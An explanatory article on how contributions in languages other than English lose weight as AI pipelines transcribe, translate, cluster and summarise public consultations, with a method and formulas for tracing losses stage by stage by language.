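# How non-English contributions lose weight in AI-assisted public deliberation, and how to trace the loss stage by stage

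## How many-language input becomes one report

A public deliberation is an organised attempt to learn what people think about a policy question after they have had a chance to reason about it. Some governments and cities run written consultations that anybody may answer. Others commission surveys with open-ended questions, or convene citizens' assemblies, in which a few dozen residents drawn by lot meet over several sessions and draft recommendations. Somebody then has to condense what people say and write into a document short enough for a minister or a city council to read. Organisers now use language models for much of that work, including in deliberations about artificial intelligence.

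A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. With further training, it can follow written instructions to translate a paragraph, shorten it or file it under a heading. Much of the training text is in English, and many other languages each make up very little of it (researchers call these low-resource languages). A model may therefore handle a contribution well in English but badly in Luxembourgish or Amharic.

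The pipeline is the processing steps that turn participants' words into the final report. A statement is one participant's contribution on one point, and it is the unit an auditor follows through the pipeline. Its weight is how much it affects what the report claims, counts or quotes.

Organisers use such pipelines mainly to handle volume. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) is based on interviews with 80,508 users of Claude, the company's language model, who answered in 70 languages within one week. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each interview would need about 13,400 hours, more than six working years, and would have to read all 70 languages. At small events, organisers use the pipelines so that facilitators can attend to the people at the table instead of taking notes.

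### The stages in order

An invented example shows what each stage does. At a consultation on AI in schools, a Portuguese-speaking mother says, "Não me importo que a máquina corrija os exames, desde que um professor assine a nota." She does not mind a machine marking the exams, as long as a teacher signs off on the grade.

The transcription stage turns audio into text in the same language, sometimes with a label for each speaker. Written consultations skip this stage. Small transcription errors can change what a contribution means. If the software transcribes the mother's *assine* as *assina*, a difference of one unstressed vowel, *desde que* means "ever since" instead of "provided that", and her condition becomes a remark about what teachers already do.

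Translation converts the original text into the organisers' working language, very often English. Some organisers translate everything at the start, so that all later stages deal with one language, while others analyse the originals and translate only the results. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), an audit of category systems that language models produce from interviews, kept its German interviews in German throughout the coding to avoid adding another step that depends on a model. Organisers can also give a model the Portuguese text and ask directly for an English summary. Translation then happens within the summarising step and leaves no intermediate text to inspect.

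The next stage is extraction, or summary, which reduces each answer or conversation to one or more short statements. Somebody has to decide where one statement ends and the next begins, and the rule can be quite mechanical. *Who Writes the Codebook?* kept respondents' turns of up to 80 words intact and split longer ones at sentence boundaries, which produced 13,166 units from 668 interviews. The models saw these units without the interviewer's questions, which the paper acknowledges can remove relevant context. An answer such as "yes, but only for the little ones" means little without its question. In the invented example, extraction might yield "accepts automated marking if a teacher approves the grade" or just "accepts automated marking".

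Filtering often happens around this point too. The same researchers began with 1,542 raw transcript records, of which only 893 passed cleaning, which required at least two turns and 30 words from the respondent. In one set of interviews, on employee engagement, they then excluded everyone who had not answered in German. That is sensible for a study of coding methods, but in a public consultation the same rule would exclude people because of the language they spoke. The 30-word minimum is not fully neutral either, because languages differ in how many words they need for the same content.

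The clustering stage sorts short statements into groups by similarity of meaning, without a list of topics drawn up beforehand. A model first turns each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings should receive similar lists. The software can treat each list as an arrow and measure how alike two statements are by the angle between their arrows. A common clustering method starts with provisional centres, assigns each statement to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. A language model then reads some or all of the statements in each group and writes a heading for it. Clio, which Anthropic describes in *Clio Privacy Preserving Insights into Real World AI Use*, groups conversations at scale in roughly this way.

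Many organisers instead use classification, in which they fix the categories in advance and a model assigns each statement to one or more of them. With either method, the mother's statement ends up under a heading she did not write, perhaps "Support for AI in schools".

Aggregation turns the groups into numbers and rankings. The organisers must decide whether to count people or statements, whether one person can count under several headings, and how small a group must be before they merge it into "other". After this stage, the mother is counted within a figure, say the 62% of parents who favour automated marking.

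The last stage turns headings, figures and a pool of possible quotations into readable prose. A person or a model picks the quotations. The one that illustrates the 62% might come from an English-speaking father who said that machines mark more fairly than tired teachers, and who set no conditions.

### The citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette

Actual pipelines rarely contain all of these stages in this order. Esch-sur-Alzette, a city of 38,000 people in Luxembourg, opened a citizens' assembly on the city's future in March 2026. MacDonald-Nelson and Terry (2026) give an insider account of how it worked in *Deliberation in Europe’s Most Multilingual Country*. Both belong to DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes such assemblies and helped design this one.

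The city sent 10,000 invitation letters in five languages and convened 40 randomly selected residents. It did not set one common working language. The facilitators first planned to mix languages at the small tables, with interpretation. Constant interpretation slowed the conversation and some members hesitated to speak, so after the first session the facilitators seated members at tables by language.

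A phone in the middle of each table ran Dembrane, an AI platform that transcribes and synthesises group conversations. It transcribed each discussion in the table's language without identifying the speakers, and members could pause the recording to keep something out of the transcript. At the end of every discussion, members and facilitators reviewed Dembrane's analysis and used a "verify" function to edit anything it had got wrong. Dembrane translated transcripts and analyses on request, so one facilitator who spoke no French could read the analysis of the French-speaking tables in English. The analyses also fed into the plenary discussion that closed each session.

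The verify step is a real safeguard because the people who know what they meant see the analysis while they still remember the conversation. But it covers only one stage. Participants who correct their own table's analysis haven't checked the translation that another table's facilitator reads, or how the plenary interprets it. And a group that edits a text together may well leave out a point that only one member held.

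Because the transcripts are anonymous, an auditor can trace a table's contributions through this pipeline but not a person's. The facilitators grouped the tables by language, so a table's language can serve as a rough proxy for the speaker's. But members who were comfortable in several languages moved between groups, and one Turkish-speaking member stayed at French-speaking tables with her husband as interpreter. Her contributions presumably entered the French transcript in his words, so anything his interpretation lost was already missing when the software processed the transcript. A count by table would also list her as a French speaker.

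MacDonald-Nelson and Terry report that facilitators found the technology a significant support and that members saw their contributions reflected back in their own words. They give no error rates for the transcripts and no count of corrections by language. Those figures would have been useful, because nobody had used Dembrane with more than two languages before and its makers had not particularly designed it for that. When the essay appeared on 11 June 2026, the assembly had not yet finished its recommendations, so nobody could compare them with what members had said at their tables.

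### Anthropic's 80,508 interviews

Anthropic's study surveyed its own active users, each of whom answered alone, so it was not a public deliberation. It is still the largest published example of the technique, and Anthropic believes it is the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever conducted. A version of Claude asked a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers, which Anthropic says it did "in the participant's own language". Since people typed their answers in a chat, the pipeline had no transcription stage. Anthropic had earlier tried the tool on 1,250 professionals.

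Claude then classified the conversations. For what people want from AI, Anthropic allowed one primary category per person. The nine categories ranged from professional excellence (18.8%), personal transformation (13.7%) and life management (13.5%) down to creative expression (5.6%). Together they account for 98.9% of respondents, and another 1% articulated no wish, so almost no one who expressed a wish fell outside the nine categories. For worries, one interview could be given several labels, and the average respondent voiced 2.3 distinct concerns.

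So a person with three worries could have all three recorded, while a person with two wishes had only one recorded. The rule was the same for every language, but it may have affected some more than others, depending on how Claude chose between two wishes in, say, Korean compared with English. The published shares can't show whether it did. Discussing the study, Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) note that "qualitative" describes the purpose of research as well as the type of data. The interviews are qualitative data, but a chart of nine percentages is a count, and any errors in the sorting carry over into it.

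One of Anthropic's own findings shows that a category heading can leave out why people want something. East Asian respondents named financial independence more often than respondents from any other region (15%). When the researchers read the quotations behind this figure, they noticed that people there often tied the wish to family duties; one Korean user needed money to care for ageing parents. The category is described in terms of financial freedom and economic security, so if the researchers had not read the quotations, they would have missed the link to family duty, and the percentage would have been the same.

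Claude also extracted representative quotations, and people then reviewed the ones chosen for publication to remove identifying details. The quotations appear in English, mostly with an occupation and a country. They have no language label, so readers cannot tell which are translations. Anthropic also does not explain in the main report whether the classifiers read the original answers or translated ones.

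The main report describes no checks by language, though Anthropic may still have run some, since the details of method and the limitations are in a separate appendix. The report does break results down by region and occupation, but region is a poor substitute for language because a respondent in India may have answered in Hindi, Tamil or English. A second analysis of the same interviews, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), acknowledges that what Claude inferred about occupation, career stage and other attributes could be wrong. Such errors would mostly blur the results if they were spread evenly across languages, but if they were concentrated in a few, speakers of those languages would be the ones placed in the wrong groups.

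Anthropic ran a check of this kind for a different study, on the values that Claude expresses in conversations. The Decoder reported that the company tested its labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. If a label changes when only the language has changed, either the labelling or the translation is at fault.

### Dropped, absorbed, or covered without citation

A statement can lose weight in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

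A pipeline drops a statement when none of its content reaches the report. In the invented example, the transcription software might turn the mother's sentence into nonsense, which a later filter removes as noise.

It absorbs a statement when it counts it under a grouping with a different meaning. It counts the mother among the 62% who favour automated marking, although she would oppose automated marking without a teacher's signature. Absorption is in some ways worse than dropping, because her statement now adds to the support for a position she does not hold.

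The remaining case involves coverage, meaning how fully a participant's view appears in a summary or report, whether or not the text cites that participant. A report may correctly state that many parents accept automated marking if a teacher signs the grade, but quote only English-speaking parents. It then covers the mother's view without citing her. In a similar case, the blog post *anthropic research subject #80,508* reports that none of its writer's answers were excerpted in the published findings of Anthropic's study, although much of the interview touched on common themes.

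A summary of contributions from 80,508 participants has to leave most things out and quote almost nobody, so a single missing voice doesn't prove unequal treatment. Treatment is unequal when speakers of one language go missing, get absorbed or stay unquoted more often than speakers of another who said comparable things, and detecting this requires comparing rates. Quotations need their own comparison because they show readers people's reasons and circumstances, and if they all come from one language, speakers of the others are represented only by numbers.

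None of these losses show in a well-written final report. Language models write smooth prose from whatever they receive, so the text reads just as well, with no visible gap, when a third of the Portuguese statements have dropped out. Absorption is even harder to spot, since every participant still appears in the totals and the percentages still add up. When a view appears in the report without a citation, the omission is easy to deny because the view itself is on the page.

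Participants are best placed to notice these losses, but they often can't check the report against what they said. Some cannot read the language it is written in, and others no longer have a copy of their own words. The blog's author was glad to have saved a copy of the interview, because the conversation did not remain in the chat history.

### What researchers have studied so far

The existing evidence comes from studies of single stages. *Who Writes the Codebook?* examines how categories are made. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) examines summarising. It generated two English summaries of each European Parliament debate, one from the English transcript and one from the original multilingual transcript, and estimated how faithfully they represented each speech. For the two Claude models it tested, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, it found a clear penalty for speaking a language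 other than English. The paper also warns that low-resource languages were hard to assess, because the debates contained few speeches in them and the embedding models used for the comparison have limits. Parliamentary speeches are also rather different from residents' conversations around a table.

*Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (2025) combines recordings, transcripts, translations and minutes of the same meetings, so a researcher could in principle trace a remark from the recording to the minutes. The meetings are not public deliberations, however, and the first release is small, with ten meetings, 24 participants, 12 languages and just under five hours of audio. It had corrected transcripts for 15 participants and corrected English translations for 13.

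There seems to be no published audit that follows the same multilingual statements from one public deliberation through every stage, from what people said to what the report quotes. Results from separate studies cannot substitute for one, because they come from different texts, languages and models. For example, a penalty measured on parliamentary speeches cannot simply be combined with an error rate from other recordings to estimate what happened to a Portuguese speaker's contribution in Esch.

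## Recording each statement's path and computing losses by language

To trace statements through a whole pipeline, the auditor gives each one an identifier and a language label, saves what each stage produces, links each output back to the statements behind it, and judges whether their content survived. The result is a trace record, a table showing what happened to each statement at every stage. Calculating losses by language from this table is simple, but the auditor must first decide what counts as one statement and what counts as survival, and most of the hard decisions are about these two questions.

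The closest published precedent is *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), a study of a student assembly at MIT. Nineteen undergraduates spent three days deliberating on campus sustainability, each recorded on a personal microphone so that the researchers knew who had said what. The researchers used a language model to pick 488 suggestions out of the transcripts and embeddings to measure how far each one lay from the assembly's final recommendations. The students drafted 29 recommendations and passed 16. This method traces ideas from speech to outcome, but it compares only those two stages, and neither of the paper's research questions concerns language.

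### Setting up the trace record

The auditor should assign each statement an identifier before any software processes the material, because a statement that never enters the record can't be counted as a loss. Filters usually cause such gaps. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (Lequeu, Labat and colleagues, 2026) draws on answers to the Grand Débat National, a nationwide French consultation of 2019. The researchers removed duplicates and answers shorter than 30 or longer than 600 characters, which reduced 355,000 contributions to 240,000. That was reasonable for a manageable research dataset, but an audit record that began after such a filter would miss about a third of the input, including the longest answers.

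Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a log that stores, for each contribution, an anonymised participant identifier, the time and round, the raw text and optional labels such as stance. The design is untested, and its list has no field for language, although the system is meant to work in many languages. An audit by language needs one field for the language the person spoke or wrote in and another for whether somebody interpreted. Software can label the language, but somebody who reads Swahili should check the labels, because if a short Swahili answer is mislabelled as English, any loss is counted under English.

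Each stage's full output then goes into the record, along with the model's name, version, instructions and settings. Language models may word things differently on a second run, so nobody can reliably recreate a missing output. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical decisions to the people and approvals behind them. Changes to a tamper-evident record leave a visible sign, which is useful when the body that ran the consultation also keeps the record.

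The record of each statement's path should also include edits by people. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026) describes BCause, a platform on which a model sorts meeting transcripts into issues, positions and arguments before a human curator reviews and edits the result. An auditor who has only the edited version can't tell whether the model or the curator left a position out.

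Links between outputs and inputs allow two kinds of search, which Zaghouani calls forward and backward queries. A forward query traces what a participant's statement influenced. A backward query starts from a passage in the report and identifies the participants whose words support it, clause by clause in the most detailed version. An audit of losses depends on forward queries because a backward query can't find a statement that left no trace in the report. Tools for both are still immature. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what AI agents do and on what evidence, found no benchmark in its catalogue that evaluates the complete chain.

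A full record also ties political opinions to individuals. Zaghouani warns that detailed attribution may discourage participants from being candid, and recommends letting them choose among levels of consent and keeping less data once the deliberation is over.

For the Portuguese-speaking mother in the invented consultation on AI in schools, the record might read like this:

| Stage | Saved output | Verdict against the original |
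|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Não me importo que a máquina corrija os exames, desde que um professor assine a nota. | Intact |
| Translation | I don't mind the machine marking the exams, as long as a teacher signs the grade. | Intact |
| Extraction | Accepts automated marking. | Condition missing |
| Clustering | Filed under "Support for AI in schools" | Absorbed |
| Report | Counted in the 62% in favour, not quoted | Not cited |

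The auditor charges this loss to extraction, where the condition first disappeared. The clustering software dealt correctly with the three words it received.

### Judging whether the content survived

Each verdict compares the saved output with the original statement, not just with the previous stage's output. Otherwise, "a teacher must sign" can become "a teacher should approve" and then "teachers stay involved", with each change looking acceptable on its own.

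The auditor also has to define "recognisably intact" in writing beforehand. A workable rule is that a statement must keep the participant's position and any conditions attached to it, but its tone and examples can be lost.

Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for such a rule. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* shows this with a toy debate in which John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste and Ringo would rather buy pastries. On BERTScore, a common measure that compares texts using word embeddings, a faithful summary scored 0.79, one that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72, and a legitimate paraphrase scored only 0.62. The researchers therefore had a model use the summary alone to reconstruct what each speaker had said, then compared each reconstruction with that speaker's own words. With this method, the swapped version scored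 0.50, below the paraphrase at 0.56. In the real debates, three expert annotators checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and found 96% of them accurate.

The method needs a summary that names its speakers, which consultation reports seldom do. It also needs a multilingual embedding model to compare, for example, a speech in Maltese with an English reconstruction. If that model places Maltese texts further from English ones than their meaning warrants, the measurement itself creates a language gap.

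So human judges are hard to avoid for small languages. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026), which sets out a minimum audit for speech software, calls for fluent evaluators from the community for each language variety. It would be sensible to have two of them judge each statement separately and to publish how often they agree. They can reduce the work by starting near the end of the pipeline. A statement that is still intact in its cluster was very probably intact at every earlier stage, so the judges need to work backwards only through the statements that are no longer intact.

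The record should include additions as well as losses. Lequeu and colleagues had language models rewrite fragments of citizens' contributions as clear, self-contained opinions, and examined 100 rewrites that human annotators had corrected. In 72% of the errors, the model had added analysis or a conclusion that the author never stated, even though its instructions forbade this. A model might, for example, rewrite the mother's statement so that she accepts automated marking "because teachers are overworked", a reason she never gave. If the record has only a yes-or-no column for survival, this rewrite counts as a success.

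### Splits, mergers, mixed speech and missing names

A single contribution can contain several statements. In the hand-annotated part of the French data, annotators divided 1,231 contributions into 2,285 units, with one to eleven per contribution. An auditor can number each unit under its contribution (412.1, 412.2) and record which stretch of text it covers. Lequeu and colleagues reasonably let some text belong to no unit, and without the recorded positions nobody can check whether that text was a greeting or an argument.

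Dividing a contribution into statements is partly a matter of judgement. Lequeu and colleagues had several annotators divide the same French contributions and scored their agreement, with 1 meaning that all units matched. The score was 0.72 when two units only had to overlap by half, and 0.42 when they had to coincide exactly. The division can also create a gap between languages. If a model divides a typical English speech into four statements and a comparable Swahili one into two, it has halved the Swahili count before anyone computes a retention rate. It is safer for people to define the units in the original recordings or texts, using the same rules in every language, and to report results per participant as well.

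Merging statements creates the opposite problem. A sentence such as "Parents want human oversight and better training for teachers" may draw on forty statements, few of which mention both oversight and training. A single column can't hold these connections, so the record needs a second table with one row for each link between a statement and a sentence.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, deal with merged sentences in summaries of reviews, tweets and news by splitting each sentence into single facts. A second model, trained to recognise whether one text implies another, then estimates the probability that each source document implies each fact, and they use that probability to measure coverage. An auditor tracing losses must also check whether the report contains everything essential in each statement, because this measure can miss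 omissions. For example, a statement that accepts automated marking and also asks for smaller classes implies the fact "parents accept automated marking", so it scores as covered even if the report leaves out the request for smaller classes.

A participant in Nairobi may start a sentence in Swahili and finish it in English. Linguists call this code-switching, and *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* requires examples of it in the test material. Mixed statements are best recorded in their own category, because the software may fail where the language changes.

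If an auditor wants proportions instead, the choice of unit affects the result. *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* measured each language's share of its meetings in both speaking time and transcript words. For speaking time, it divided each silence equally between the languages on either side. Word counts, like a 30-word minimum, put languages that express more in each word at a disadvantage. Swahili, for example, needs only one word, *hatutakubali*, for "we will not agree". If the only transcript comes from software, the count also leaves out any speech the software missed.

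Recordings often lack speakers' names. Diarisation software can separate the voices and label them Speaker 1, Speaker 2 and so on, but the labels may hold only within one recording. A resident who spoke at three meetings could then be counted as three people. For this reason, *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which classifies speakers in city council meetings, does not track repeat attendance.

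Context can fill some of the gaps. In *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026), a language model inferred from meeting transcripts whether each speaker belonged to the government or the public. Two research assistants did the same for 1,300 speakers and agreed with the model 87% of the time. The model chose "government" where the assistants chose "public" 91 times, and the reverse happened 46 times. The researchers reread ten of the 91 cases and found no clear mistake by the model, so the human labels were not certain either. If an auditor inferred speakers' languages this way, errors that favored one language would shift speakers from another language's count into its own. Where no speaker labels exist, as in Esch, the auditor can only trace tables or sessions and should say so.

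### The formulas

Once every statement has a verdict for every stage, dividing statement counts gives the losses for each language. Here n₀ is the number of statements in a given language that enter the pipeline, and nₖ is the number still intact after stage k.

- Retention rate of stage k: rₖ = nₖ / nₖ₋₁
- Cumulative retention after stage k: Rₖ = nₖ / n₀ = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ
- Relative retention of stage k: qₖ = rₖ in this language / rₖ in the reference language
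- Share of voice after stage k: nₖ in this language / nₖ in all languages together

The second formula works because each intermediate count appears once above the line and once below it, and cancels. Relative retentions multiply in the same way, so the ratio for the whole pipeline is the product of the ratios for its stages. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(overall relative retention) = ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₖ

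Dividing each term by the total gives that stage's share of the gap. If the language fares better than the reference language at a stage, that stage's share is negative, and the shares still add up to 100%.

A later stage occasionally repairs an earlier error, as when a translation model produces the right word from a garbled one. The auditor can count the repaired statement as retained at that stage. The formulas still work, although the stage's retention rate may then exceed 100%.

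### A worked example

Suppose a consultation receives 800 statements in English and 200 in Swahili, and the organisers work in English. The invented figures below show how many statements remain after each stage, with the retention rate in brackets.

| Stage | English | Swahili | Relative retention | Logarithm | Share of gap | Swahili share of voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 800 | 200 | | | | 20.0% |
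| Transcription | 784 (98.0%) | 170 (85.0%) | 0.867 | −0.142 | 13% | 17.8% |
| Translation | 784 (100%) | 153 (90.0%) | 0.900 | −0.105 | 9% | 16.3% |
| Extraction | 706 (90.1%) | 130 (85.0%) | 0.944 | −0.058 | 5% | 15.6% |
| Clustering | 640 (90.7%) | 91 (70.0%) | 0.772 | −0.259 | 23% | 12.4% |
| Citation | 160 (25.0%) | 13 (14.3%) | 0.571 | −0.560 | 50% | 7.5% |
| Whole pipeline | 20.0% | 6.5% | 0.325 | −1.124 | 100% | |

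The report cites 20% of the English statements and 6.5% of the Swahili ones, so a Swahili statement is about a third as likely to be cited as an English one. Swahili statements make up a fifth of all statements but account for 13 of the 173 citations.

About half of the logarithmic gap arises at the citation stage. If the 91 remaining Swahili statements were cited at the same rate as the English ones, the report would cite about 23 of them, and the overall ratio would rise from 0.325 to 0.57. Completely fixing this stage, the worst of the five, would therefore still leave a Swahili statement with little more than half an English statement's chance of being cited. The report would also cite about 23 Swahili statements if the citation stage stayed as it is and the two languages had equal rates at all four earlier stages.

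Raw counts would point the wrong way, since the citation stage removes 480 English statements and only 78 Swahili ones.

Ratios can also hide a large difference in loss rates when almost all statements survive. At transcription, the relative retention is 0.87, but the software loses 15% of the Swahili statements and 2% of the English ones, so a Swahili speaker is more than seven times as likely to lose a statement. An audit should print the loss rates next to the ratios.

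Share of voice is probably the easiest figure to explain to a city council, but it depends on how large a group was initially. At the same retention rates, a language that supplied half of the input would end with about a quarter of the citations, which sounds far less alarming than 7.5%. Relative retention would be 0.325 in both cases, so it is better for comparing languages.

Each stage's share of the gap shows where statements disappeared, but the error that caused the loss sometimes happened at an earlier stage. For example, a transcript can be good enough to count as intact and still contain one wrong noun that later puts the statement in the wrong cluster. To find where a loss began, the auditor needs to do a stage swap, which means replacing one stage and rerunning the rest.

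### Low citation rates in good reports

The invented report leaves 80% of English statements uncited, which is normal for a summary of a thousand contributions. Deliberation is also supposed to discard some ideas. Poole-Dayan and colleagues examined the 100 suggestions with the least visible effect, those furthest from the MIT assembly's final recommendations. They classed 54 as concrete policies and judged 13 of these to be actionable, distinct from the existing recommendations and overlooked. The other 46 of the 100 either overlapped with existing recommendations or expressed priorities and values. These are the researchers' own judgements of a single assembly, and other readers might have found more than 13 oversights, but they show that an auditor can't treat every untraceable statement as a failure.

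Matching a language's share of citations to its share of the input is also not always the right target. Li and colleagues give the example of a hotel with 67% positive reviews, which mostly make the same two points, and 33% negative reviews, which spread evenly over four. A summary that gave positive reviews two thirds of its sentences would have to repeat itself. Similarly, if the English speakers in a consultation mostly say the same few things while the Swahili speakers raise many different ones, a good report may cite Swahili statements more often than their share of the input would suggest. In the reverse case, it may cite them less often.

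A language group may also care about different topics. Suppose that most of the Swahili statements concern school fees, and that the report quotes hardly anyone on fees in any language. The citation stage could then show a ratio of 0.571 without any preference for English. Computing the citation rates separately for each topic would reveal this, though somebody might still ask why fees received so little space. (Whether a group is large enough to be owed a place of its own is a question for justified representation, a standard from voting theory.)

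### Uncertainty when a language group is small

Thirteen citations is a small number. If the person who compiled the report had chosen different but equally good quotations, there might have been nine or seventeen, and the ratio would have been 0.225 or 0.425. An audit should therefore give each ratio with a 95% interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions.

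For a ratio of two proportions, the usual method works on the logarithm. With 13 of 200 statements cited in one language and 160 of 800 in the other, the standard error is

√(1/13 − 1/200 + 1/160 − 1/800) ≈ 0.277

The auditor multiplies this by 1.96, adds the result to and subtracts it from ln 0.325, and exponentiates both values. The interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.56. All of it is well below 1, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the size of the gap is uncertain, since a Swahili statement could be anywhere from about a fifth to just over half as likely to be cited as an English one.

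The estimates for single stages are even less certain. The same formula gives a range of 0.34 to 0.96 for citation and 0.88 to 1.01 for extraction. Because the extraction range includes 1, that stage may have treated the two languages alike. The finding that citation accounts for half of the gap is also only an estimate.

If one of 20 Swahili statements were cited, the ratio would be 0.25 and the interval about 0.04 to 1.7, which is compatible with both severe exclusion and favouritism. The formula is unreliable at such small counts, and it cannot be used when no statement is cited, because zero has no logarithm. In that case, the auditor can calculate how often an equal chance of citation would produce the same result. If ten Swahili statements each had the English chance of 20%, the report would cite none of them about one time in nine.

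These intervals assume that statements are independent, which they are not when one person makes several. If every participant made five statements, and the outcomes for one person's statements were weakly correlated, at 0.1, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, and the interval for the whole pipeline would widen to about 0.17 to 0.62. A simpler approach is to draw participants at random from the trace record, with replacement, keeping each person's statements together, and recompute the ratio. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the ratio varies. This requires knowing who said what, which is another reason to record speakers.

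Merging all small languages into one "non-English" group gives a narrower interval but can hide differences between them. If German statements survive as well as English ones and Swahili statements do not, the merged figure will understate survival for German and overstate it for Swahili. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* compromised by grouping languages according to how many Wikipedia articles exist in each, as a rough guide to how much text the models had seen in training. Organisers who run many consultations can instead combine results over time. Li and colleagues do something similar with a measure called Coverage Parity, which averages, over many summaries, how far each group's coverage lies above or below the average, so that chance differences cancel out and persistent ones remain.

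For a small pilot, *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* accepts a modest test set if the researchers report the number of speakers, utterances and minutes of audio. It calls for larger samples and confidence intervals for claims about a deployed system. In the example, almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 13 Swahili citations, so judges' time is best spent on the smaller language. If an auditor traced all 200 Swahili statements but only a random 200 of the English ones, and found that 40 of the English statements were cited, the interval would be about 0.18 to 0.59. This is hardly wider than before, and the auditor would have 600 fewer statements to check.

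## Transcription: speech that is misheard, invented or left out

The worked example assumed that transcription software loses 15% of Swahili statements and 2% of English ones. Speech researchers usually count wrong words rather than lost statements, but a transcript with very few wrong words can still reverse what somebody said.

### Word error rate

The standard measure, word error rate, is the number of substituted (S), missing (D) and inserted (I) words in a transcript, divided by the number of words the person actually spoke (N):

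Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The Portuguese-speaking mother's sentence about exam marking has 16 words. Four faulty transcripts of it would score as follows:

| Fault in the transcript | Errors | Word error rate | Effect on her statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four articles missing (*a, os, um, a*) | 4 missing | 25% | Clumsy but intact |
| *Obrigado por assistir* ("thank you for watching") added at the end | 3 inserted | 18.75% | Intact, followed by words she never said |
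| *Não* missing | 1 missing | 6.25% | She now objects to machine marking |
| *assina* instead of *assine* | 1 substituted | 6.25% | Her condition becomes a remark |

A transcript with a higher error rate can do less harm than one with a lower rate. In a contribution of 100 words, ten wrong articles would give an error rate of 10% without changing the speaker's position, while one missing *não* ("not") would give a rate of 1% and could turn support into opposition. *mu-bench* (2026), a test of transcription for telephone services, makes a similar point about names, addresses and account numbers, where a single misheard item has consequences.

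Researchers can count errors only in the words that matter. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate error rate for technical terms, dividing the errors on those terms by the number of times speakers used them. An auditor could do the same for negations, conditions and numbers, with a method that suits each language. Swahili, for example, puts the negation inside the verb, so *hatutakubali* ("we will not agree") becomes *tutakubali* ("we will agree") if the software misses the first syllable. A list of separate negative words would not catch that error.

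Inserted words can push the error rate above 100%, which means the transcript has more errors than the speech had words. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) reports such rates for every version it tested of Whisper, OpenAI's freely available speech recognition model. The large-v3 version scored 121% on Bambara, a language of Mali.

Some studies count wrong characters instead of words, partly because languages such as Thai and Chinese do not put spaces between words. Character error rates are usually much lower. Writing *assina* for *assine* gets one of 83 characters wrong, counting spaces, or 1.2%. If eight characters were wrong, each in a different word, half of the mother's words would be wrong, but her character error rate would still be just under 10%.

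### From sound to text

Transcription software has to detect speech, identify the language, work out the words and, in many systems, separate the speakers. A statement can disappear at any of these steps, even though some models combine several of them.

Speech detection marks where somebody is talking and cuts the recording into short segments, because many transcription models handle long audio badly. If it misses a quiet voice at the far end of the table, the later steps never receive that speech. If a segment starts slightly late, it loses the beginning of the sentence, where the mother said *não*.

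For *MUSCAT*, Sinhamahapatra, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recorded six conversations in which one person spoke English and the other spoke German, Turkish, Chinese or Vietnamese. When people cut the English-Turkish recording by hand so that each segment contained one language, Whisper's word error rate was 19.9%. It rose to 32.5% when software trained to tell speakers apart made the cuts, and to 57.4% with software that looks mainly for pauses. When an English speaker wore glasses with built-in microphones, Whisper's error rate was 15% on the recording from the glasses and 39% on the same speech from a small microphone array on the table. Many assemblies record with a single phone in the middle of the table.

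The software next identifies the language. If it picks the wrong one, it may write the words in a related language or another script, translate them, or skip them. In one of the German conversations, Whisper transcribed the English "Okay, I have another question" as "Okay, Ich habe noch eine Frage". The translation kept the meaning, but an auditor who labelled languages from the transcript would count an English speaker's question as German. A Luxembourgish speaker's remarks could be miscounted as German in the same way.

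*Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta's account of a system for more than 1,600 languages, shows how many errors this step can add. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, one model's character error rate fell from 11.8% to 7.9% when the researchers told it which language and script to expect. Most of the improvement came from recordings it had previously transcribed in the wrong language or script. On FLEURS, a standard test in which people read sentences aloud in 102 languages, the rate fell only from 7.5% to 7.1%.

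The model works out the words by combining the sound with patterns it learned in training about which words tend to follow one another. Where it had few recordings to learn from, it is more likely to replace an unfamiliar word with a common one. Speech that mixes languages is particularly hard to transcribe. In the Vietnamese part of *MUSCAT*, Whisper's error rate was 24% overall and 45% on the English words that speakers mixed in; in the German part, the rates were 12% and 39%. At a consultation on AI, the English words in a Vietnamese sentence may well be the names of the systems under discussion. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, writes that practitioners in Malaysia choose Whisper because it copes comparatively well when the language changes mid-sentence, which is consistent with these error rates if the alternatives are worse.

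The *MUSCAT* figures come from only about 65 minutes of audio and eleven speakers. The speakers made the reference transcripts by correcting Whisper's output, which probably makes Whisper look slightly more accurate than it is.

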